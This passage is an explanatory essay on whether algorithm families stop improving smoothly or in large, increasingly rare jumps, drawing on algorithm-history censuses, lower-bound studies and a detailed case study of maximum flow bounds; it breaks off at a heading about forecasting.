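# Do mature algorithms stop improving gradually or in steps?

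## What do gradual slowing and step-like exhaustion mean?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a computational problem, such as putting a list in order or finding the shortest route between two towns. Once one procedure works, people look for others that need fewer operations, and for well-known problems that search has gone on for decades. Progress eventually slows, because some problems require a minimum number of operations and, even where no minimum is known, good ideas get harder to find. The gains could shrink until they are negligible, or they could stay large but come less and less often.

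Two surveys of the historical record found different patterns, which can both be right because the surveys measured different things. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) collected the histories of 113 textbook problems and found large, infrequent improvements. It counts an improvement only if it changes how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem, so it leaves out smaller gains. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked mainly at working programs, such as chess engines and solvers for logic problems, and found incremental improvements that form a fairly smooth curve. It mostly used running times, ratings and records, which also reflect small gains.

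### Searching a list: families, complexity and limits

Suppose a computer holds a fixed list of n names and has to answer many questions of the form "where in the list is this name?" All the algorithms that solve this problem make up an algorithm family. The simplest member reads down from the top and in the worst case inspects all n names. If the list is in alphabetical order, binary search does much better: it looks at the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Each look halves what is left, so a list of a million names takes about 20 looks instead of a million. (The ordering has a price. Demaine, Ku and Solomon, in *Lecture 4*, of MIT's introductory algorithms course, put the cost of building a sorted array at about n log n operations, which pays off if there are enough searches.)

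Asymptotic complexity describes how the number of operations grows with n, ignoring constant factors. Reading down the list is O(n) and binary search is O(log n). To measure an improvement, Sherry and Thompson divide the old algorithm's operations by the new one's at a chosen n. Switching to binary search gives a factor of 1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000 for a million names, but only 16 / 4 = 4 for 16 names.

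A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a given kind can solve a problem in fewer than a stated number of operations. *Lower Bounds*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois, gives a short one for searching a list. It represents any search procedure as a tree of yes/no questions. A list of n names has n + 1 possible answers (n positions, plus "not in the list"), and each answer needs its own end point in the tree. A tree d questions deep has at most 2^d end points, so d must be at least log2(n + 1), which for a million names rounds up to 20. The number of questions binary search needs already grows at this rate, so no algorithm of this kind has a better asymptotic complexity.

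Headroom is the improvement still possible before a limit, measured in factors of ten. Finding a name by reading down a list of a million leaves a headroom of about 4.7, the base-10 logarithm of 50,000, and switching to binary search uses all of it.

The room for improvement was exhausted only for algorithms that the proof covers. The proof assumes that every question has a fixed number of possible answers. But hashing computes a storage address from the name, and that computation has as many possible outcomes as there are addresses. Demaine and colleagues show that a hash table finds an item in a constant expected number of operations, regardless of the list's length.

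A search that already uses the fewest possible comparisons can still be made faster. *Array Layouts for Comparison-Based Searching* (2015) compared four ways of arranging an ordered list in memory. The Eytzinger layout, combined with code that fetches data before the search needs it, was the best choice across a wide range of list lengths. This layout stores the middle element first, then the middles of the two halves, and so on. Algorithmica's *Static B-Trees* describes another layout that makes searches up to eight times as fast as the standard C++ routine. A catalog of asymptotic complexity would not show these gains.

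### Why the scale is logarithmic

Improvements to algorithms multiply, so a logarithmic scale is the natural way to measure them. Let P(t) be the number of problems that the best algorithm known at date t can solve in the time the family's first algorithm took to solve one, and let y(t) be the base-10 logarithm of P(t). A hundredfold improvement adds 2 to y whether it comes first or last. On an ordinary axis, three hundredfold improvements in a row would look like a single large one, because the last jump, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, would fill 99% of the chart's height. On the logarithmic scale, a constant percentage gain per year is a straight line, so slowing is a downward bend from that line.

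This choice affects the answer because, as Grace points out, progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. If programmers keep doubling the speed of a chess program, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, grows linearly. So "slowing" needs a stated measure, and y is the natural one for algorithm families.

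### The patterns as formulas

Smooth deceleration is slowing in which successive improvements shrink, so that y levels off along a curve such as the logistic, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens at a ceiling:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

L is the ceiling in factors of ten, k sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the date when y reaches half of L. The curve climbs fastest at t0, and the yearly gain falls after that. Late in the curve, the headroom, L - y(t), and the yearly gain both shrink by a nearly constant fraction each year (about 18% if k = 0.2).

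A stepped history is a sum of jumps:

y(t) = sum of J_i over all jumps with T_i ≤ t

T_i is the date of the i-th jump, and J_i is its size in factors of ten. A plateau is a period between jumps when the best known performance of the algorithm family does not improve. Step-like exhaustion is slowing in which the jumps stay large but the waits between them lengthen, until no more jumps follow. A step-and-wait model is a statistical model of these jumps that treats both the waits and the sizes as random.

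In gradual slowing, successive improvements get smaller, while in step-like exhaustion the waits between improvements get longer. Visible steps on a chart don't distinguish the two, because every discovery has a date and so any history looks like a staircase up close. A staircase of many ever-smaller steps is effectively a smooth curve.

Some algorithms improve in steps that also get smaller. For the problem of cutting a polygon into triangles, the University of Illinois notes list algorithms that take O(n^2), O(n log n), O(n log log n), O(n log* n) and finally O(n) operations, where log* n is a function that grows so slowly that it equals 5 at a million. For a polygon with a million corners, ignoring constant factors, the first improvement cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 50,000, and the other three together cut it by a factor of about 20. The abstract of *There’s Plenty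 of Room at the Top*, an article on computing after Moore's law (the long run of regular hardware gains from smaller transistors), forecasts that future gains from software and algorithms will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will also suffer from diminishing returns.

There are two other possibilities. Progress could continue at a constant exponential rate, y(t) = gt, without slowing. Or it could include smooth refinement between jumps, which adds a slowly rising term to the sum of the J_i. List search looks like the second pattern when measured by running time, with a very large gain from binary search and then further gains from better memory layouts.

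### One family over sixty years

An imaginary algorithm family improves by a factor of 10^6 in 60 years, which would be about 26% a year at a constant rate. In the gradual case, it follows a logistic curve with L = 6, k = 0.2 and t0 = 20. Because a logistic curve never reaches zero or its ceiling, performance starts at 1.3 rather than 1 and ends just short of a million. In the step-like case, the family makes three jumps of 100x, in years 5, 15 and 35, so each wait is twice as long as the one before.

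| Year | Logistic: performance | Logistic: gain over the last 10 years | Jumps: performance | Jumps: years since the last one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1,000 | 193x | 10,000 | 5 |
| 40 | 780,000 | 4x | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 60 | 995,000 | 1.03x | 1,000,000 | 25 |

At year 20, someone watching the logistic family has no reason to expect a slowdown. The curve is at its steepest, 0.3 factors of ten per year, and extending it in a straight line gives 10^15 by year 60, which is a billion times too high. Someone watching the jumps makes a similar mistake by extending the average rate, since two jumps of 100x in 20 years project to 10^12 by year 60. The second wait was twice as long as the first, but this is weak evidence that the waits are getting longer. If jumps arrived at random at a constant average rate, the second wait would be at least twice as long as the first a third of the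 time.

By year 40, the gain per decade on the logistic curve has fallen from 193x to 4x, and fitting the curve puts the ceiling close to 10^6, which is correct. In the stepped history, a 100x jump happened only five years ago, as large as any before it. An observer who goes by the size of improvements will think the family is still improving well, and projecting the 40-year average forward gives 10^9 by year 60. The only warning is that the wait for each jump has grown from 5 years to 10 and then 20.

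At year 60, the logistic family has gained 3% in a decade, and an observer can reasonably expect little more. The stepped family has gained nothing for 25 years, but its future is much less clear because its record so far would be the same whether or not another jump is coming. If the waits keep doubling, the next jump is due in year 75 and will take performance to 10^8, but if there is no headroom left, it will never come.

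Coarse data would hide most of the difference between these two patterns. In blocks of 20 years, the logistic family gains 2.9, 2.9 and 0.1 factors of ten, and the stepped family gains 4, 2 and 0. Both look like a field where progress is running out. Telling them apart requires the dates and sizes of individual improvements.

### Three reasons for a plateau

A plateau can mean that an algorithm family has reached a proven limit. The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. As Sherry and Thompson recount, the statistician Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with an O(n^3) solution. O(n^2) and O(n log n) algorithms followed within two years, and in 1982 Kadane found an O(n) algorithm. No algorithm can improve on that complexity, because one that might have to look at every number needs at least n operations. Further progress, if possible,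 requires changing the problem or the kind of algorithm, as hashing did for search.

A plateau can also mean that the next idea is hard to find. Further improvement is possible, or at least nobody has proved it impossible, but capable people are trying and failing to achieve it. Sherry and Thompson raise this possibility when they discuss why discoveries became rarer after the 1970s, suggesting that researchers may already have "fished out" the easy improvements. This kind of plateau could end next year or in fifty years, and more effort should shorten the expected wait.

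A plateau may also occur because few people are looking for improvements. Sherry and Thompson suggest this may explain why some algorithm families show little or no progress. They also suggest that approximate algorithms, which give up a guaranteed exact answer for speed, may have drawn researchers away from exact ones, though they note that slow progress on exact algorithms could instead have pushed researchers into approximation. Where neglect is the cause, the length of a plateau is poor evidence of how hard the problem is, and a modest effort might end it.

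A true limit, neglect, and a hard-to-find idea all produce the same flat line on a chart, so telling them apart takes other evidence. A matching lower bound establishes the limit. Counts of papers or researchers help show whether the problem is neglected. The evidence for a hard-to-find idea is mostly indirect: many people are working on the problem without progress, and there is no matching bound.

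### The connection to machine learning forecasts

Developers of machine learning systems keep finding training methods that need less computation to reach a given level of performance. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to match the old one. Forecasters want to extrapolate these gains, but even the current rate is poorly known. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 1x (no reduction) to 50x per year across the three model families it used for calibration. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists among the field's unanswered questions whether the gains come from many small improvements or a few large ones, and whether they follow a smooth trend or arrive in bursts. The histories of older algorithms may offer guidance, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews several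 of them, including Sherry and Thompson's catalog, as background to its own estimates.

What a forecaster should watch depends on how progress ends. If gains in machine learning efficiency slow gradually, they will shrink for some years before they stop, and the forecaster can use the shrinkage to estimate the ceiling roughly. If the gains end in a step-like way, the last big one may be as large as those before it, and a few years without a big gain could be either the end or an ordinary gap between jumps. A fitted curve is then of limited use, and the forecaster needs to estimate how likely another jump is and how large it would be.

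## What does the largest catalog of algorithm histories show?

Sherry and Thompson's census is the largest collection of dates and sizes of individual improvements across many algorithm families. By its count, a typical textbook problem has had only one or two improvements since its first algorithm, and improvements have become rarer since the 1970s. The census is much weaker evidence about the years between improvements, because its counting rule leaves out most of what could have happened then.

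### How the census works

Claims that algorithms have improved faster than hardware used to rest on a few examples. In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers made such a claim for "many areas" based only on data about linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson wanted a broader sample, so they took their problems from textbooks. They compared the courses at 20 leading universities, picked 11 fields that most of the programs share, and chose one widely used textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s. Some fields, such as bioinformatics, have no early textbooks, so they ended up with 57 books.

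The authors took their list of problems from the chapters, subheadings and indexes of these books. To exclude teaching exercises, they required at least one research paper on each problem, which left 113 algorithm families. They then searched journals, theses, course material and Wikipedia for other algorithms that solve the same problems. The data come from more than 1,137 research papers and the textbooks.

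Sherry and Thompson count an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers its family's worst-case asymptotic complexity, which is how fast the number of operations grows with input size on the hardest inputs. They chose the worst case because it needs no assumptions about which inputs are typical, and because papers report it more often than any other measure. They exclude algorithms that save memory, divide the same work among several processors, need a quantum computer or give approximate answers. They also exclude faster methods for special cases, unless a textbook treats the special case as a separate problem.

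The census covers 113 families with an average of eight algorithms each, or roughly 900 in total. Only 276 are either the first in their family or an improvement on what came before. Subtracting the 113 first algorithms leaves 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family. The other 600 or so algorithms did not lower their family's complexity. For example, David Gries published a linear-time algorithm for the maximum subarray problem in 1982, but Kadane's algorithm was already linear. Some of these algorithms may have been better in other ways.

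### Most of the gains went to a few families

Just under half of the families show little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1000% a year on average. (*Algorithm Improvement*, a later keynote talk on the same census, gives 13%.) The families in this top group started with an algorithm whose number of operations grows exponentially with n, and someone later found one whose number of operations grows only polynomially, such as n^3.

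Matrix chain multiplication is one of them. The problem is to find the order of multiplying a series of matrices that requires the least computation, and checking every order takes exponential time. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) traces the improvements. Richard Bellman invented dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller subproblems, in 1953, and Godbole used it in 1973 to solve this problem in O(n^3). Hu and Shing reached O(n log n) in the early 1980s. Ramanan proved a matching lower bound about a decade later, so no further asymptotic improvement is possible.

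Some algorithm families made all their progress almost at once. Building an optimal binary search tree, a lookup structure that accounts for how often each item is needed, originally took exponential time. In 1971, Knuth published an O(n^2) algorithm and Hu and Tucker reached O(n log n). Sherry and Thompson record no better exact algorithm since.

Long waits are normal in this catalog. From 1940 to 2019, a family with an O(n^3) algorithm had an average 1.55% chance per year of moving to O(n^2). If that chance were constant and there were no other way to improve, the average wait would be about 65 years. For a move from O(n^2) to O(n), the chance was 0.5% per year, and the average wait under the same assumptions would be 200 years. These averages mix families that could still improve with families that could not, so they are not forecasts for any one problem.

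It is less clear whether the improvements stay large. For a maximum subarray problem with a million numbers, the move from O(n^3) to O(n^2) was worth a factor of 1,000,000, the move to O(n log n) another 50,000, and the final move to O(n) only 20. The jumps shrank even on a logarithmic scale, from 6 factors of ten to 4.7 and then 1.3, because the usual complexity classes are closer together near O(n). Going from n^3 to n^2 removes a factor of n, while going from n log n to n removes only a factor of log n. A family that moves down through these classes will therefore show shrinking jumps, as polygon triangulation did. Sherry and Thompson don't report whether second and third improvements are generally smaller than first ones, so their finding of "large, but infrequent" improvements does not rule out shrinking steps.

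### An annual rate can hide a plateau

To compare families with each other and with hardware, Sherry and Thompson turn each family's improvement into an average annual rate. They start with the performance ratio, the old algorithm's operations divided by the new one's at problem size n. The average rate over t years is then:

annual rate = ratio^(1/t) - 1

The improvement depends heavily on n. For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored point closest to a given one, it is a factor of 15 at n = 100 and about 4 million at n = 100 million. A single step from O(n) to O(log n) gives both figures, since 100 / 6.6 is about 15 and 100,000,000 / 26.6 is about 3.8 million. At n = 1 million, the same step gives a factor of about 50,000, as it did for binary search. A step from O(n^2) to O(n log n) gives the same improvement as one from O(n) to O(log n) at any given n, because both operation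 counts are n times larger.

Suppose that in the 77 years from 1940 to 2017, a family made one such step and no other progress. (The calculation excludes earlier years because otherwise the rate for an algorithm from ancient Greece would be close to zero.) At n = 1 million, the family's annual rate of improvement would be 50,000^(1/77) - 1, or 15%, the same as the median family's in the census.

| Problem size | One step from O(n) to O(log n) | That step averaged over 77 years | Median family in the census |
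| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thousand | 100x | 6% a year | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 50,000x | 15% a year | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 33 million x | 25% a year | 28% a year |

The median rates are about what one ordinary improvement in a working lifetime would produce, though this match doesn't prove that the median family made exactly one such step. A family that jumped in 1950 and then didn't improve for 67 years has a rate of 15%, and so does one that didn't improve for 70 years and then jumped in 2010. Someone who took 15% as a forecast would expect a fourfold gain over the next ten years, but the most likely outcome in a family like these is no gain.

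The 1000% figure describes a typical year even less accurately. Going from 2^n to n^3 operations at n = 1,000 is an improvement of about 10^292, which averages out to a factor of 6,200 every year for 77 years. Nobody working on such a problem saw yearly gains like that, because the whole improvement came when the problem moved from exponential to polynomial time. At the other end of the scale, the paper counts a family's move from one exponential algorithm to another as zero improvement, on the grounds that large problems were out of reach before and still are. Some families listed as having no improvement therefore did get better algorithms, which could matter for small problems.

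The choice of t can also distort the rate. *The Space Race* (Rome, 2023), a companion study of how much memory algorithms need, calculated the annual rate of improvement between each improvement and the one before it, then averaged those rates for each family. This method ignores the time since the last improvement. If a family's only improvement was a 50,000x step ten years after its first algorithm, its rate would be 195% a year, no matter how long it had gone without another.

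The rates are still useful for comparing total gains. At n = 1 thousand, 18% of families improved faster than computer hardware, compared with 30% at n = 1 million and 43% at n = 1 billion. But hardware improved steadily over the period, so its average rate is close to what users saw from year to year, whereas an algorithm family's average rate usually isn't.

### Does the counting rule create the steps?

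Every history in the census moves in steps because the census counts only changes in complexity. If programmers had doubled the speed of a sorting routine every five years without changing its O(n log n) complexity, the census would show a flat line. The flat stretches are partly a product of this method, so they don't show that nothing improved.

The small number of steps is still a real finding, because the rule counts small improvements as long as they are asymptotic. Moving from O(n^2.9) to O(n^2.8) counts, even though it gains only a factor of 4 at n = 1 million. Families could have had long runs of such steps, which would have looked almost like a smooth curve, but the average of 1.44 improvements per family means that few did.

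Sherry and Thompson worried that ignoring constant factors could also make the census exaggerate the gains from new algorithms, if those algorithms usually have better complexity but larger leading constants. The leading constant is the number that multiplies the main term of an operation count, such as the 4 in 4n. Matrix multiplication is the classic case. Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, which are usually impractical because their constants are so large.

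To check, the authors estimated how many steps the algorithms take, including constants. Only 11% of the papers state this, so the authors worked it out from pseudocode where they could. For example, Counting Sort has four loops that each run through n items, so they gave it 4n steps. They were able to estimate the steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families. Including constants barely changed the size of the improvements. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by 28% on average, which is negligible next to the asymptotic gain. The authors warn that the remaining families could be different, since complicated algorithms may have constants that are both larger and harder to work out.

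This check supports the total improvement shown for each family, but it doesn't test whether improvement really stopped during the plateaus. It compares only the first and last algorithms of each family. If someone halved the number of steps an algorithm takes, either between those two or after the last asymptotic improvement, the comparison wouldn't show it. Counting steps in pseudocode also leaves out gains from better use of memory, such as the improved layouts for searching a list. Grace's survey, which measured working programs and so included these gains, found smoother progress.

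### Why did improvements become rarer?

Algorithm development peaked in the 1970s, when 23 new families appeared and 34% of existing families improved. The share that improved fell afterwards. Liu, who used an earlier version of the data, gives 33% for the 1970s and 7% for the 2010s. If every family had the same chance of improving, the average wait for an improvement would have risen from about 30 years to about 140 at those rates.

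This looks as if improvement ran out in steps, but the same totals could arise if some algorithm families had stopped improving for good while the rest continued at their old pace. Sherry and Thompson suggest theoretical limits, harder ideas and a move to approximate methods as causes, but only theoretical limits have been tested directly on the same list of problems.

#### How many families have reached their limits

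Liu, whose thesis Thompson supervised, looked for the best proven lower bound for each of the 113 families and measured the gap by dividing the best known algorithm's complexity by that bound. In 64% of families, the complexity matches the bound, so no asymptotic improvement is possible. In another 15%, the gap grows more slowly than n. Liu describes these families as very close to optimal, but the category would include a gap of √n, which is a factor of 1,000 when n is 1 million.

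Few algorithm families can still make the largest kind of jump. Liu found only 4 in which the best algorithm and the lower bound are far enough apart to allow an exponential improvement. The other 109 can't repeat the kind of jump that put 14% of families in the top group. Of the 82 families whose algorithms and lower bounds are both polynomial, 50 are already optimal, and 32 of those 50 run in O(n), which means the time to solve the problem is proportional to the time it takes to read the input.

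The 64% figure may be too high. Liu treats NP-hard problems, a class for which no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm, as having reached their limit if their algorithms are exponential. This relies on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. Even if it is true, one exponential algorithm can be much faster than another. At n = 50, an algorithm that takes 1.5^n operations needs about 600 million, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^15. Her table marks 16 families as NP-hard or NP-complete, and moving them out of the optimal group would reduce the share to about half. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) also gives the share as "around half" when it cites her work, but doesn't explain the difference. A fuller version of Liu's study has yet to appear in a journal, and the *Research* page of Algorithm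 Wiki, where the group publishes its data, lists it as a working paper.

Other features of the data push the estimate the other way. Many of the lower bounds in Liu's table are trivial, reflecting only the time an algorithm needs to read its input. Where such a bound leaves a gap, the algorithm may already be optimal even though no one has proved it. Sequence alignment, which asks how many single-character edits turn one string into another, had an O(n^2) algorithm by 1968. Researchers proved a matching lower bound only in 2015, so for 47 years no one could tell whether the family had reached its limit. Their proof relies on a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

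#### How much of the decline the limits explain

Combining the two studies suggests that roughly 16% to 20% of the families that could improve in the 2010s did so. About 8 of the 113 families (7%) improved that decade. If 64% of families are at their limit today, about 41 can still improve. Some of the 8 may have reached their limit by improving, so between 41 and 49 families had room to improve when the decade began. The estimate assumes that all 8 improvements came from this group.

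That is two to three times the headline figure of 7%, so limits explain a good part of the decline. They probably don't explain all of it, because at least 33% of the families with room to improve must have improved in the 1970s. Leaving out families that were already optimal can only raise that share. But the calculation rests on about 8 families, and some of those it counts as having room to improve may already be optimal, though no one has proved it. If the true share of optimal families is well above 64%, limits could account for nearly the whole decline.

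Whatever remains could reflect harder ideas, less effort or both. The census doesn't record how many people worked on each problem, so it can't separate the two. Some evidence suggests that attention moved elsewhere. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s, parallel algorithms, which divide work among processors, have improved for more problems than sequential ones have. According to Li and colleagues, progress on exact sequential algorithms peaked in the 1970s and on parallel ones in the 1980s, while work on approximation is still growing. This order fits a shift of interest, but slow progress on exact algorithms could have caused that shift.

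The age of the problems may also matter. The maximum subarray problem had its last improvement five years after its first algorithm. If families tend to improve soon after someone poses the problem, a fall in the number of new families will lower the overall share that improves, even if young problems improve as fast as ever. The number of new families did fall after the 1970s. One reason could be the selection method, since recent problems have had less time to get into textbooks.

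### Memory and approximation

Later studies from the same MIT group applied this approach to other kinds of progress. They can show whether the pattern holds beyond operation counts, but they aren't independent checks because they use nearly the same list of problems and also measure progress by asymptotic complexity. Their list has five more problem families after the researchers clarified ambiguous groupings.

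*How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 800 algorithms from 118 families. It measures auxiliary space, the memory an algorithm needs beyond its input and output. Most papers don't report this, so the group had to work out 638 of the values itself, as Rome's earlier thesis explains. The group used the same ratio and annual rate as the original census, but counted words of memory instead of operations.

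Nearly 80% of families had no asymptotic improvement in memory use. In all the others, the annual rate of improvement was higher than the 3% a year by which access to DRAM, the usual type of main memory, has sped up since 2000. Most also beat the 24% annual growth in DRAM capacity. Gains in memory are thus even more concentrated than gains in speed. One reason is that there was often little to gain, as the best algorithms for 84% of problems need no more than a linear amount of extra memory. Researchers may also have had little interest in memory use, since only 14% of papers that introduced an algorithm analyzed it. Rome and colleagues don't say how the improvements were spread over time, so we can't tell from their results whether the gains came in a burst like that of the 1970s.

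In the catalog, progress on one measure sometimes comes at the expense of another. In 17% of families, the algorithm with the best time complexity is not the one with the best memory use, and this share has grown by 1.79 percentage points per decade. The maximum subarray problem had this tradeoff from 1978, when Shamos's algorithm was faster than its predecessors but needed slightly more memory, until 1982, when Kadane's algorithm was best on both measures. When a family has such a tradeoff, a single performance curve can't describe all of its progress.

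Li and colleagues also collected 332 approximation algorithms, which give up some accuracy in exchange for speed. Of the 118 problems, 60 had no approximation algorithms to collect and another 30 had none that suited the analysis, which left 28. Again, few families benefited, with about 20% of all problems gaining a significant asymptotic speedup. When Li and colleagues converted the gains into annual rates at particular problem sizes, 85% to 90% of problems showed no noticeable benefit over the best exact algorithm, several had rates above 1000%, and very few fell in between.

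Improvements are much less concentrated in time than in particular families. In every decade since the 1970s, approximation has brought improvements to between 8% and 12% of the 118 problems, or 9 to 14 problems. If these all belong to the 28 problems in the final data, a third to a half of that group improved in each decade. Exact algorithms as a whole reached that level only in the 1970s. Progress on data structures, which organize stored data so that programs can search or change it quickly, seems to be slowing gradually. *On Algorithmic Progress in Data Structures and Approximation Algorithms*, Li's 2024 thesis covering about 250 data structures, found that significant gains have been "slowly on the decline".

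Individual approximation histories also differ in shape. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every stop once and returns to the start. All known exact algorithms take exponential time, but one approximation algorithm finds a route at most 1.5 times the shortest in O(n^3). Li and colleagues followed the version with straight-line distances, which made an enormous jump with the first polynomial-time approximation and several smaller ones as the exponent fell. Approximation algorithms for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network made no such jump. One from 1999, which can overestimate each distance by up to 2 steps, needs about 220 times fewer operations than the standard O(V^3) method when the network has V = 1 million points. Exact algorithms have sometimes caught up with gains of this size.

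## How did one heavily studied problem, maximum flow, progress?

Researchers have worked on maximum flow for seven decades, so its record is detailed enough to show how large each improvement was and how long it took to arrive. The census reports only averages, which hide these details. The improvements shrank during the 1980s until little seemed left to gain. Larger improvements then came in 1998, 2021 and 2022 for networks whose capacities are whole numbers, but nothing comparable has followed for networks with arbitrary real capacities.

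### The problem

The maximum flow problem is to send as much as possible through a network from one point, the source, to another, the sink, without exceeding the capacity of any link. Suppose a source S has a pipe to each of two towns, A and B, and each town has a pipe to a sink T. These four pipes can each carry 10 litres a second, and a fifth pipe, from A to B, can carry 1. The maximum flow is 20 litres a second, 10 through each town, because the two pipes leaving S can carry no more.

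Ford and Fulkerson's method, from 1956, repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and fills it. It can also send flow backwards along a pipe that already carries some, which cancels part of an earlier choice. An unlucky choice of routes makes this slow. If the method starts with S–A–B–T, the narrow pipe limits the flow to 1 litre. It can then take S–B–A–T, which cancels the flow from A to B and adds only 1 more litre. Alternating between these routes takes 20 rounds, and would take 2 million rounds if the four large pipes carried a million litres each. Edmonds and Karp's rule is to always take a route with the fewest links, which needs only two rounds on this network whatever the capacities are.

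### Seven decades of bounds

Chen, Kyng and colleagues made the most recent large step in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022). The table compares their worst-case bound with the main earlier ones for a network with n = 1 million nodes, m = 10 million edges (links) and a largest capacity of U = 1 million.

| Year | Algorithm | Bound | Capacities | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
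| 1956 | Ford–Fulkerson | nmU | Integers | 10^19 |
| 1970 | Dinic | n^2 m | Any | 10^19 |
| 1972 | Edmonds–Karp, shortest route | nm^2 | Any | 10^20 |
| 1972 | Edmonds–Karp, widest route | m^2 log U | Integers | at least 2 × 10^15 |
| 1974 | Karzanov | n^3 | Any | 10^18 |
| 1980 | Galil–Naamad | nm log^2 n | Any | 4 × 10^15 |
| 1983 | Sleator–Tarjan | nm log n | Any | 2 × 10^14 |
| 1988 | Goldberg–Tarjan | nm log(n^2/m) | Any | 1.7 × 10^14 |
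| 1998 | Goldberg–Rao | min(n^(2/3), √m) m log(n^2/m) log U | Integers | 10^13 |
| 2013 | Orlin | nm | Any | 10^13 in theory |
| 2021 | Interior point method for dense networks | (m + n^1.5) log U | Integers | at least 2 × 10^10 |
| 2022 | Almost-linear algorithm | m^(1+o(1)) log U | Integers | at least 2 × 10^8 |

In these counts, every constant factor is 1 and logarithms are base 2. "At least" marks bounds that hide further factors, which are also counted as 1. In the last row, o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as m grows, so m^o(1) grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of m, though it can still be very large at realistic sizes. At a billion operations a second, 10^19 operations take about 300 years, 10^13 take under three hours and 2 × 10^8 take a fifth of a second.

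Some of the bounds in this table did not improve on the best earlier bound for this network. Edmonds and Karp's shortest-route bound is larger than Ford and Fulkerson's here, and would be smaller only if capacities exceeded 10 million. It has the advantage of not depending on capacities, but Dinic's 1970 bound shares that advantage and is ten times smaller on this network.

Orlin's O(nm) bound is correct for large enough networks, but on this network neither of the two algorithms behind it gets near 10^13 operations. Dadush, Orlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* that the bound comes from taking the better of the two. Orlin's own algorithm takes nm + m^(31/16) log^2 m operations, and the second term is about 2 × 10^16 here. The other, by King, Rao and Tarjan, reaches O(nm) only when m is well above n log n, which is 20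 million for this network.

### Where the large steps came from

In each round, Dinic's algorithm keeps only the edges that lie on a shortest route from source to sink, then sends flow until every such route contains a full edge. The result is called a blocking flow. The shortest remaining route is then at least one edge longer, so the algorithm needs at most n – 1 rounds. A round takes up to nm operations if the algorithm updates edges one at a time. Sleator and Tarjan's dynamic trees store stretches of partly filled routes and update a whole stretch in about log n operations, which reduces a round to m log n operations and the total to nm log n.

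Goldberg and Tarjan's push-relabel method moves flow along one edge at a time instead of looking for complete routes. While it runs, more flow can enter a node than leaves it. Each node has a label, like a height, that estimates its distance from the sink. The algorithm pushes a node's excess flow to a lower neighbor, or raises the node's label if it has no lower neighbor. Every operation involves only one edge or one node, so programmers can choose whatever order of operations works best.

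Goldberg and Rao returned to blocking flows but gave edges with plenty of spare capacity a length of zero, so only the tighter edges count towards the length of a route. Karczmarz and Pilarski (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited*, identify Goldberg and Rao's algorithm as the first to beat nm by a power of the network's size, ignoring its dependence on log U.

The steps of 2021 and 2022 came from combining continuous optimization with fast data structures. An interior point method starts from a permitted flow and improves it in small moves, using a penalty to keep the flow on every edge away from the edge's capacity limit. Daitch and Spielman's 2008 algorithm needed about √m moves, and each move required solving a system of equations like the one for currents in an electrical circuit. Spielman and Teng had already shown how to solve such a system in little more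 than m operations, so the total was about m^1.5. The 2021 algorithm used data structures to avoid redoing most of this work at every move.

Chen and colleagues instead use many more moves, m^(1+o(1)) in total, but each takes very few operations. Each move reroutes flow around a cycle in the network. The best cycle gives the most improvement per unit of length, where edges close to their limits count as long. Finding it from scratch would take at least m operations per move, and at least m^2 over the whole run. But few edges change much between moves, so a data structure can maintain a collection of trees that connect the whole network and rebuild only parts of them. On average it finds a good enough cycle in m^o(1) operations, which keeps the total at m^(1+o(1)).

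### The sizes of the steps and the waits

For arbitrary capacities, the bound at this network size starts at 10^19 in 1970. It falls by a factor of 10 in 1974, about 250 in 1980, about 20 in 1983 and about 1.2 in 1988, then stays flat for 38 years. Orlin's bound, even if it held at its theoretical value, would add only one more drop, by a factor of about 16. Karczmarz and Pilarski confirm that nobody has improved on nm by a power of n or m since the 1980s, and Dadush and colleagues call such an improvement a long-standing open problem.

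The chart for integer capacities also starts at 19 in 1956, but it looks quite different. Sixteen years later, Edmonds and Karp's second algorithm, which picks the route that can carry the most, lowers the value by 3.7. The value then falls by 1.0 in 1983, 0.08 in 1988 and 1.2 in 1998. It falls again only after 23 years, by 2.7 in 2021 and 2.0 in 2022.

The sizes of the last two steps are uncertain. Goldberg and Rao's bound includes its logarithmic factor, while the 2021 bound omits several. Omitting the factor from the older bound as well would reduce the 2021 step from about 500x to about 30x. The 2022 step is 100x before accounting for the factor its bound omits. A table with more intermediate results would also split some of the earlier steps.

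One of the results left out shows how small refinements had become. Chen and colleagues list a 2021 algorithm that improved the m^1.5 bound to m^(1.5 – 1/58), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 million edges, that lowers the bound by a factor of 1.3. A year later, their own result removed a factor of nearly √m, or about 3,000, again ignoring hidden factors.

### What a forecaster in 1998 would have inferred

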